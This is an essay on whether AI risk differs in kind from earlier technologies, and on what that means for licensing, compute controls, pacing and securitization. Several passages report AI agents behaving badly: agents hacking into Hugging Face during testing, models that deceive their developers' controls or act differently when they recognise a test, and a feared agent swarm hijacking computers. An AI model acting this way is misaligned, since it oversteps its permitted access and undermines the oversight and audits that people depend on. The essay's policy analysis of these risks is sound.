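Nobody made a comparable single decision about the internet. Judge Easterbrook mocked the idea of a separate internet law at a conference in 1996, but he was arguing about how lawyers learn. He said that a course collecting cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and poor veterinary care would teach little, because the useful principles belong to contract, injury and property law. He made the same point about computers, and warned that legislators often make mistakes, especially when technology is moving fast. He wanted clear general rules, property rights where they were missing, and room for people to bargain.

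The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1999. He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the physical or technical setting in which people act. A shopkeeper who sells pornography can see that a customer is ten years old, but a website, as engineers had built the web, could not. The law against selling to children had relied on sellers seeing their customers, so it stopped working online even though nobody had amended it. Programmers could make the law effective again by building in a way to check age, or weaken it further, without any legislature voting on the change. Lessig concluded that lawyers should study the internet because it shows how much regulation happens in code, but he did not ask for a separate body of law.

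Both men turned out to be partly right. Courts applied ordinary contract, fraud and copyright law to most online disputes. In 1997 the Supreme Court refused to apply broadcasting's weaker free-speech protection to the internet. It struck down most of a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, partly because websites had no practical way to check ages. In 2025, when age-checking technology was available, the court upheld a Texas law that requires some websites to check visitors' ages.

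But Congress did give the internet one important rule of its own. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, was liable as a publisher for what a user posted, because it moderated its message boards. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed the next year, bars courts from treating such services as the publisher of other people's content. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter can still be sued, so treating the internet as special made its rules looser.

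### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s the US government listed strong encryption software as a munition, together with tanks and warships, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials readily licensed only weak versions, typically with a 40-bit key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second.

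| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Officials could raise or lower the permitted key length, but their decision to treat encryption as a different kind of technology, a weapon, proved impossible to defend. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption programs but refused a licence for a disk of the same programs. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back in. Foreign companies sold strong encryption to customers whom American companies had to turn away. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

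President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and put it under the Commerce Department, and in January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with any key length after a single review. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys that the old rules had required for exports, because programmers had never removed support for them.

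Nuclear controls depended on material that inspectors could weigh, a few sites that they could watch and a government that owned nearly everything. Encryption had none of these, because the mathematics was public and anyone could copy the software for free. AI resembles nuclear technology in that a few factories make the most advanced chips, which a government can count, but a model whose weights are public spreads as easily as the encryption program PGP did.

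### What the answers settled

| Case | Answer | What triggers the rules | Who acts | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered organisms, US | Same in kind | Mainly the product's use, with exceptions based on how it was made | FDA, EPA and the Department of Agriculture | Varies with the statute |
| Engineered organisms, EU | Different | The technique; from 2028 also the size and type of change | National authorities and EU bodies | The developer |
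| Nuclear power, US | Different | Fissile material, reactors and what reactors make | One commission | The applicant |
| Online speech, US | Mostly the same, with a special shield | The harm, under general law | Courts | Usually the person who complains |
| Encryption exports, US, to 2000 | Different | Purpose and key length | State, then Commerce | The exporter |

In each case, the judgement about whether the risk differed in kind had the most effect on what triggered regulation and which agency was responsible. Congress created a commission for nuclear power because it had decided that no existing body would do, a decision that plainly fits Calo's moderate test of exceptionalism. For biotechnology, the United States assigned each product to the agency that already handled similar products.

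The burden of proof was less settled. When a technology is found to be the same in kind as older ones, the burden in the existing law applies to it. A company that wanted to sell an engineered pesticide had to show EPA that it would not do unreasonable harm. A company that made an engineered industrial microbe had, under the chemicals law of the time, only to notify EPA, which then had 90 days to find a reason to intervene. The White House also changed the burden while continuing to treat genetic engineering as nothing special. In 1986 it promised that developers would have to demonstrate safety before selling a product. In 1992 the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Exercise of Federal Oversight Within Scope of Statutory Authority* told agencies to use their discretionary powers only where a risk was unreasonable. A critic at the Environmental Defense Fund said that this put "a heavy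 burden on federal agencies" (Los Angeles Times' *Bush Loosens Controls on Biotech Industry*).

How strictly a technology was regulated depended even less on whether it was judged different in kind. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria under the ordinary rules for medicines, which required clinical trials and a factory inspection. Ten years later it decided that companies could usually sell food from engineered plants without its approval, though it invited them to consult it. The FDA saw genetic engineering as nothing special in both cases, but medicines had strict rules and new plant varieties had hardly any. Nuclear power had the same basic statute from 1954, under which utilities ordered more than 200 reactors by 1978 and then none for about 30 years. Safety requirements had grown after accidents and lawsuits, but high interest rates and slower growth in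 electricity demand were also major reasons orders stopped.

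## Which policies depend on the answer

Many people who debate AI policy expect more to depend on whether the risk differs in kind than it did for earlier technologies. In his May 2026 essay, Thompson wrote that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really disagreements about whether AI is normal. He describes a normal technology as one that can cause bubbles, monopolies and lost jobs, and whose products can be dangerous until regulators catch up, as happened with meatpacking and coal mining in the United States. People who think AI is not normal expect models to build successively better models, whereas cars, Thompson noted, changed the world without improving themselves.

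Thompson could understand a plan that treats AI as normal and lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. He could also understand one that treats AI as abnormal, which he said "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" against products that are too dangerous to sell. He judged AI abnormal because it develops abilities that even its makers do not foresee.

Governments often stop companies from selling dangerous products. Since 1938 an American drug maker has had to show the FDA that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and since 1962 that it works. Congress made those rules because a bad medicine can kill people who have no way of checking it themselves, and it did not first have to decide whether medicines were a new kind of technology. Someone who wants a similar rule for AI needs evidence of AI's dangers, but may not need to show that AI is an abnormal technology.

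### Three marks of extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had not defined an extraordinary regulation, so they proposed three features that identify one. An extraordinary intervention tends to be precautionary, meaning that it restricts people to prevent harm that has been predicted but not yet observed. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government limits what an AI company may release because a criminal might misuse it. It also bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention doesn't need all three features to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be.

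Ordinary drug approval has one of the three marks, because it is precautionary. It lacks the other two because it falls on the company whose product would do the harm and rests on a statute that Congress passed. A licence for AI models would have two marks if it were meant to stop criminals from misusing them, and one if it were meant to stop the models from doing damage by themselves. The count does not depend on whether the technology is new, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their marks apply to any powerful technology. They consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. They also place voluntary testing before release low on the scale.

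### Nonproliferation and resilience

Nonproliferation policy limits who can obtain a dangerous capability. The standard example is nuclear weapons, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that keeping them scarce has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium. The core techniques are common knowledge, determined rivals can match the best models within months, and open-weight models are not far behind. A government trying to keep an AI capability scarce would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and might end up controlling where researchers can work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates of such controls to say where they would stop. They also consider the approach brittle because a single cheaper training method could undo it everywhere at once.

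They cite the internet as a warning. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. Export controls on encryption were also loosened.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover, whatever its source. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster, but nobody restricted access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim this was painless, since for a while 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person can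 match have existed for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they could test their own systems from the inside. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would also catch an attacker who never used AI.

Resilience can also appeal to people who don't think AI is a normal technology. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that resilience becomes more valuable as AI accidents grow more severe and spread more easily. He also claims that a country that manages accidents well could, even with a modest advantage, overtake one that reached advanced AI first. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while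 a more careful one gains 80 and loses 10. The careful country nets 10 more a year, but if it starts three years later, it begins 180 behind and needs 18 years to catch up. Jackson's argument holds in this example, but a finance minister facing elections might not wait that long.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue most persuasively against rules that burden developers for crimes committed by strangers. But they wrote before July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. A law requiring companies to isolate and monitor their agents during tests would have none of the three marks, because it would fall on the company responsible, respond to harm that had already happened, and go through a legislature. It would also leave the ability to hack as widespread as before, so the objection that rivals catch up within months would not apply in the same way. Resilience at Hugging Face would have helped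 too, but the attack would have been easiest to stop inside OpenAI.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that such a law is ordinary product safety regulation, and they already support audits, monitoring and limited access. In that case, they could accept a policy that many people justify by calling AI abnormal, even though they are prominent critics of that idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor may also undervalue a short delay in criminals getting a new model. Suppose 10,000 hospitals and utilities run software with flaws that the model can find, and defenders repair 2,000 of them a month. If criminals get the model on the first day, all 10,000 are exposed. If they get it three months later, 4,000 are still exposed, and after five months none are. Nonproliferation that lasts only a few months can be worth having, provided defenders use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before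 release can give defenders more time to prepare.

The case for resilience is weakest on practical grounds. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, and its proponents admit that the American government is bad at this, which is why emergency powers look attractive. They want the government to improve, but give little reason to expect it will before the next generation of models arrives. Resilience also depends on somebody being left to recover, so it cannot protect against ruin itself.

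### Two rules for acting on a risk

Some people who think AI risk is different in kind would replace cost-benefit analysis with a cap on the probability of catastrophe. For example, a regulator using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would take a precaution that costs 1 unit and removes a risk completely if the probability times the loss is more than 1. A regulator using a 0.1% cap would take it if the probability is more than 0.1%, whatever the loss.

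| Probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | Act | Act |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | Do not act | Act |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 5 | Act | Do not act |

The two rules give the same result for the loss of 500 and different results for the other two, where each rule is stricter once. The cap does not restrict the largest loss in the table, because its probability is slightly too low, so a cap is not always the more cautious rule. It is stricter than cost-benefit analysis for losses below 1,000, the point at which 0.1% times the loss equals 1, and looser above that. A cap meant to guard against the worst outcomes therefore has to fall as the loss grows, and a cap that always equals 1 divided by the loss is the same as rule A.

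The rules still treat cost differently. If the precaution costs 20 units, rule A rejects it in all three cases, while rule B requires it even when it removes an expected loss of only 5 or 0.5. That makes sense only for somebody who could not recover from a single loss, such as a household whose entire savings are 50. A cap therefore needs a justification for ignoring cost, usually the risk of ruin.

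A cap also avoids one dispute about AI, because it doesn't require an estimate of the loss. People who disagree about whether future generations count can disagree about the loss by a factor of millions, so they will reach different answers under rule A, but they will reach the same answer under rule B if they agree on the probability. However, if some experts put the probability at 1% and others at 0.05%, they will reach different answers under rule B too, and for AI the probability is the number that people know least about.

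Legislators have used caps for old and familiar hazards. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that the EPA must set national limits for air pollutants such as ozone without considering what it would cost to meet them. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Laboratories later learned to detect traces too small to do noticeable harm, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the ban. The food law's history suggests that a cap set without regard to cost or the size of the risk can become hard to defend as measurement improves.

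### Six proposals

Most AI policy proposals depend on how probable and severe the harm is, how quickly it arrives, whether anybody can reverse it, and whether the danger responds to safeguards. People can investigate each of these without agreeing on whether AI risk differs in kind from other technological risks.

| Proposal | Facts that support it | What a claim about kind adds |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Small failures are probable, and worse ones could have similar causes | Nothing |
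| Outside audits | Safeguards work when staff apply them, and staff sometimes don't | Nothing |
| Liability | Severity is within what a developer can pay, and money can make up for the harm | Nothing |
| Licensing before release | Harm is severe, nobody can reverse a release, and tests can detect the danger | Possibly a different burden of proof |
| Compute controls | Harm is severe, progress is fast, and dangerous abilities need many chips | Possibly a different trigger |
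| A pause | Harm could be final, and progress is outrunning safeguards that more time would improve | A reason to act before harm and to ignore cost |

American pilots have reported near misses to a NASA scheme since 1976, and starting it did not depend on treating aviation risk as exceptional. The case for a similar scheme in AI is stronger if the worst loss is irreversible, because people would have to learn from near misses rather than from the loss itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California's incident rules with the EU's that found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to qualify on their own, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

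In most of 2026's incidents, staff switched off protections, set up isolation wrongly or overlooked alerts, and an outside auditor could have noticed any of these problems. Models that recognise tests, an ability that can be measured, make audits harder because an auditor who examines only the finished model may see its best behaviour. Auditors of such models therefore need deeper access, to training records and logs of what agents did inside the company.

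Liability works when the company that caused the harm can pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected liability is only $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $500 million on safety, although twenty times as much would be worth spending. Compulsory insurance closes part of this gap. The rest comes from the severity of the loss, and classifying the loss as a new kind would not change the calculation.

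Licensing before release makes sense when a developer wants to publish model weights, because published weights cannot be recalled. But a licence works only if the tests behind it are informative. Licensing would also have missed the July attack, the best-documented incident. OpenAI never intended to release one of the main models involved, so a regulator waiting for an application would not have seen it.

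One argument for compute controls is that officials can count advanced chips more easily than they can judge software. But the computing power needed for a given ability tends to fall as methods improve. If it halved every year, an ability that now takes ten times a legal threshold would fall below the threshold in a little over three years. Regulators would then have to keep tightening the controls, which is the escalation Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

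The case for a pause depends heavily on whether anybody would use the time well. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Now that models can deceive and attack, he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. His change of mind did not depend on whether AI was a new kind of technology. Bourgon wants more than extra time, because he doubts that anyone can make current methods safe. Justifying a temporary pause requires evidence that safeguards are late, while justifying a permanent ban requires evidence that they will not work, or a judgement that no benefit is worth the risk. The claim that AI risk differs in kind matters most to the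 case for a permanent ban.

### The burden of proof, the trigger and early action

The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose regulators tolerate one serious failure in 1,000 uses, and a new model goes through 1,000 realistic trials without one. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. If the developer has to show that the model meets the limit, it must run about 2,000 more trials without a serious failure, whereas the model goes on sale if the regulator has to show that it breaks the limit.

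Software companies can normally sell a product without prior approval, so requiring AI developers to prove that a model is safe before selling it needs a justification. One justification is that AI differs in kind from other technologies. Another is that AI can cause harm as severe and as hard to detect as medicines can, so its developers should have to prove safety as drug makers already do. The comparison with medicines has the advantage that people can check it feature by feature. It is weaker if tests on AI are much less informative than clinical trials, because developers may then be unable to prove that even a safe model is safe, and the licensing requirement would become a ban without anyone having voted for one.

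The regulatory trigger is the feature that brings a product under a rule. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, agree that general-purpose AI breaks the assumptions of earlier AI law, which legislators wrote for systems that do one thing, such as scoring loan applications. They mention a New Mexico bill that requires disclosure of the factors in the data behind an output, which a lender could provide but a chatbot developer mostly could not. Yet they conclude that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and these uses share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as the computing power used in training. Those properties are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. Wang and colleagues would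 regulate uses and strengthen the other points at which people can stop harm.

They accept a difference of kind but still argue against the special category that usually goes with one. Their advice suits lending and hiring, where the harm depends on how somebody uses the model. It suits hacking less well. Schwab and colleagues argue that developers determine some of a model's abilities during training, and every product built on the model inherits them. In July there was no product or customer use for a regulator to examine. Rules for abilities of that sort seem to need a trigger based on the model itself, but for most other harms a trigger based on use is better.

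The last policy question that might depend on whether AI risk differs in kind is whether to act before any harm has occurred. Aviation regulators also act before a crash, but they have seen other crashes. Nobody has seen people lose control of an AI system and be unable to regain it. Acting without such an example would be justified if the harm would be irreversible, it would arrive too quickly for people to respond, and tests would give little warning. People often seem to mean this combination when they call AI risk different in kind. A legislature would do better to write these three conditions into law, because a court can hear evidence about each of them but would struggle to judge whether a risk differs in kind.

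Governments have so far been slow to regulate AI systems for their abilities alone. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, counting the EU as one. They found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the 20 jurisdictions except the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

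### AI laws in late 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest example of a separate category. It sets duties for general-purpose models and adds more for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may argue otherwise. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Other regimes already impose similar duties. The category changes what triggers the duties and shifts the burden of proof a little, because the developer has to rebut the presumption, but it does not make companies wait for a licence.

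California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumptively in the EU's special tier but falls outside California's law. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks, and all developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model using deception against its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one in July, which injured nobody, would probably qualify only under the deception clause, if at all. Harms that build up over years fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk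 because no single incident is large enough.

The California law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all came from a strategy that left open whether AI risk differs in kind from other technological risks. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported these laws because in 2023 and 2024 it could see that AI might become very dangerous, but not how. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real hazards, while transparency would provide evidence for better laws later. People who regarded AI as a normal technology could support the same laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency among the measures on which both sides agree.

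The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials examine the most advanced models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers as controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is not a law, and the companies took part voluntarily, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

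On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The grander name placed no new legal duty on the companies. The accord also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor's marks do not measure strictness, since it is close to the lightest form of oversight available, yet the president made it without Congress.

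### Aircraft rules and a slower pace

In June, Amodei called for binding rules like the FAA's. He compared the most capable AI models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Goel reports in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* that models above a compute threshold would have to undergo tests in four areas: cyber security, biological weapons, AI autonomy and automated research. The government could block or delay an unsafe model. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI models regulated like airplanes* adds that this power would cover only those four risks and come with protections against political favouritism.

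This proposal treats AI risk as different in degree, at least on paper. The rules would extend a familiar regime, though AI evaluators lack the accident record and list of parts that aircraft certifiers have. Amodei limited the comparison to the present stage of AI. He wrote that the most powerful systems may later look less like aircraft and more like "weaponisable nuclear materials". He expects AI to move from one reference class to the other as it improves, so he does not have to choose between them now.

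By September Amodei was also asking for a slower pace, which has no equivalent in aviation. The FAA does not tell Boeing how soon it may start designing its next aircraft, and has no reason to, because an airliner cannot design its successor. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offered no calculation for these estimates, and the limits he proposed would bind other companies' leaders. But his reasons concern how fast AI is developing and how it responds to safeguards, so researchers can test them.

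At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into five principles for a law. Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The economist Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, called this the biggest question in the debate over pacing.

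The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future frontier models. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report, quotes Amodei's suggestion that the wait might be 60 to 90 days at first and that an authorised body could extend it considerably. If every model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most four rounds of improvement a year, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule would not limit how much models improve in each round.

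Much would depend on how "significantly" was defined. A developer could improve its model in steps of 5%, none significant on its own, and after 30 steps the model would be more than four times as capable on whatever scale the regulator used. The regulator would therefore have to measure the total change since the last model that went through a full wait. Anthropic says it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles about every four months, as Anthropic has estimated, six weeks is roughly a third of the doubling time.

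Amodei's two positions are compatible because aircraft-style testing governs what a company may release to the public, while the waiting period governs what it may do with the model in its own laboratories. A regulator could accept one and reject the other. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, that rivals elsewhere catch up within months, applies more strongly to the waiting period, since a company in a country without the rule could keep going. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

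Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection would be equally strong if AI were as ordinary as banking, and a law with an independent regulator would address much of it. Congress has not passed such a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal legislation had largely stalled but might move after Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside his company.

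Some legislators consider these measures too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Of the measures under discussion, this one depends most on the claim that AI risk differs in kind, because it bans a whole category of AI without weighing tradeoffs. It therefore needs a definition of superintelligence that a court can apply, and Guilmain told the Canadian committee he could not give one. The White House's usage is too broad for this purpose, since its "super intelligence" now also covers software that would correct a gym member's squats.

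## What the claim does in public argument

When Thompson wrote that treating AI as abnormal compels the government to adopt extraordinary rules, he moved from describing a technology to giving the state permission to act. Political scientists have studied that step for other dangers since the 1990s. Some think the way people describe a danger matters as much as the danger itself. If they are right, calling AI risk "different in kind" could change policy even if the claim is false. Psychologists have tested how much word choice influences people, though their best-known experiments are about crime.

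### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that calling something a security issue is an act, just as making a promise is. A speaker, usually an official or a recognised expert, claims that something valuable, such as the nation, will not survive unless the government steps outside its normal rules. They called this claim a securitizing move. It becomes securitization only if an audience accepts it, whether or not the danger is real. The government can then do things that voters would otherwise reject, such as acting in secret.

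After the attacks of September 2001, Congress took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which gave the government wide new surveillance powers. In May 2019 the British House of Commons declared a climate emergency. A month later the government tightened its emissions target by an ordinary order under an existing act, and nobody gained emergency powers. Politicians spoke of an emergency in both cases, but their audience agreed that normal rules should give way only in the first.

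Critics have raised several objections to the theory. Thierry Balzacq objected that words do little by themselves, and that the speaker's standing and the audience's circumstances decide most cases. Didier Bigo argued that police forces and border agencies build up their powers through databases and routine procedures, without any dramatic speech. Rita Floyd argued that the theory should consider whether the threat is real, because emergency measures can be right when it is and the response fits it. Her objection is the most serious one for AI, because people disagree about whether the threat is real. The theory gives no way to distinguish an astronomer who warns of an asteroid from a demagogue who invents an enemy, since both are making a securitizing move.

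### Threats and risks in American documents

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies securitization theory to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. It separates the language of threat, in which a speaker points to an enemy and asks for exceptional measures, from the language of risk, in which a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned China 696 times. Of the coded passages in that report, 10.7% concerned militarisation and 3.3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6% concerned militarisation and 20.3% regulation.

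Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so a defence commission tends to write about adversaries. If so, the wording may follow from policies an institution already favours rather than cause them. The theory also requires an audience to accept what it reads, and their counts can't show whether any did.

They classify the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction as threat language because it presents humanity as endangered and lists AI alongside nuclear war. This classification is debatable, since the statement uses the word "risk", names no enemy and asks for no particular measure. They classify three declarations from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk language, although one also warns of existential danger to humanity. The declarations ask for research and international governance.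 A person can therefore claim that AI could end humanity without asking anyone to suspend normal politics.

The claim's effect also depends on whom the speaker wants to protect. If American officials fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, the safeguards they impose at home make other countries safer too. If they fear that China will build advanced AI first, the same alarm gives them a reason to hurry, though most people who warn about extinction want AI companies to slow down. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AI as generally capable as people. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an unbeatable lead.

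In their view, many AI policies need no securitization. Rules that make developers report their training runs and test results resemble those for medicines and aircraft. They expect a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. The EU has already taken a step towards this through ordinary legislation, which requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above a computing threshold.

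### What a comparison brings with it

In public debate, people usually argue about whether AI risk differs in kind by comparing AI to something else. In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 such comparisons and listed what each one emphasises to policymakers. The table gives four of them, and its last column adds something each one tends to hide.

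| AI compared with | What it draws attention to | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Races between states and proliferation | Anyone can copy software, and most uses are civilian |
| Electricity | Use across the economy, and who gains or loses | A system may search for ways around its safeguards |
| A product | Purchasing and product safety rules | Harm can happen during development |
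| A black box | Opacity and loss of human control | People made the decisions behind the system |

Maas thinks these comparisons, like ways of classifying petrol fires, are more or less suitable for a purpose, and that none is simply wrong. The danger is that people forget they chose a comparison, which may then enter a law that no longer fits the technology.

Comparing AI with nuclear technology can lead writers towards security policy, but it does not determine which policy they choose. An Irish Times columnist defends the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (June 2026) on the ground that AI might also do great harm. He proposes that the United States and China agree on an AI disarmament treaty, though he expects regulation to fail. But the potential for great harm does not by itself mean that treaty inspectors would have anything to count. Makrehchi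 also compares AI's worst risks to nuclear technology, but he thinks treaties may be too slow because AI spreads much faster. He prefers audits, incident reports, tracking of computing power and export controls.

Rejecting a comparison can also have effects. Maas recounts that in the early 1950s Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers came to treat computers only as tools for human thought, and researchers turned to managing large complex systems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "artificial intelligence" until 1987. Meanwhile, the US defence research agency DARPA was spending $1 billion on machines meant to think.

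### The costs of each claim

People who call AI risk different in kind may ignore useful experience with other technologies. Someone who thinks earlier technologies offer no guidance might attribute the Hugging Face attack to the strangeness of AI and pay less attention to the overlooked alerts and missing protections, which are familiar security problems.

They may also invite governments to assume powers that are hard to revoke. Wæver warned that states can use securitization to extend their power without good reason. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. For AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention mass surveillance to detect dangerous technologies as an extreme possibility. That surveillance would have to continue for as long as people could build such systems, so the emergency would have no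 natural end.

Calling AI risk an ordinary matter of degree can give people false comfort. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford and used to work at the White House, argued in a talk to journalists that past technological revolutions are poor guides to the speed and scale of AI. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* summarises her as saying that comparisons with the Industrial Revolution give a false sense of security because they make people feel they already know how to cope. Rosen pointed out that experts disagree about whether anyone can make AI agents reliably follow human intentions, and that governments know little about models that companies have not released.

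An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) makes the kind of comparison she criticises. It places AI beside steam, electricity and computing, and adds that AI's full economic effect will take time if history is a guide. That may be a good forecast of productivity, but a reader could easily take it as a forecast about safety too.

The Industrial Revolution should never have comforted anyone. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and Parliament created a professional factory inspectorate only in 1833, after children had worked long hours in such mills for two generations. Rosen's complaint therefore applies mainly to people who remember the economic growth but overlook the 62 years before the inspectorate.

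The word "normal" has a similar problem. In *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025), Ethan Zuckerman was sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but worried that the word implies that AI behaves in understandable ways. For about a day in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspected an ordinary cause, an engineer's mistake in Grok's standing instructions. But her evidence included Grok's own description of those instructions, and Zuckerman noted that the chatbot could have made this description up.

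### Whether the wording has effects of its own

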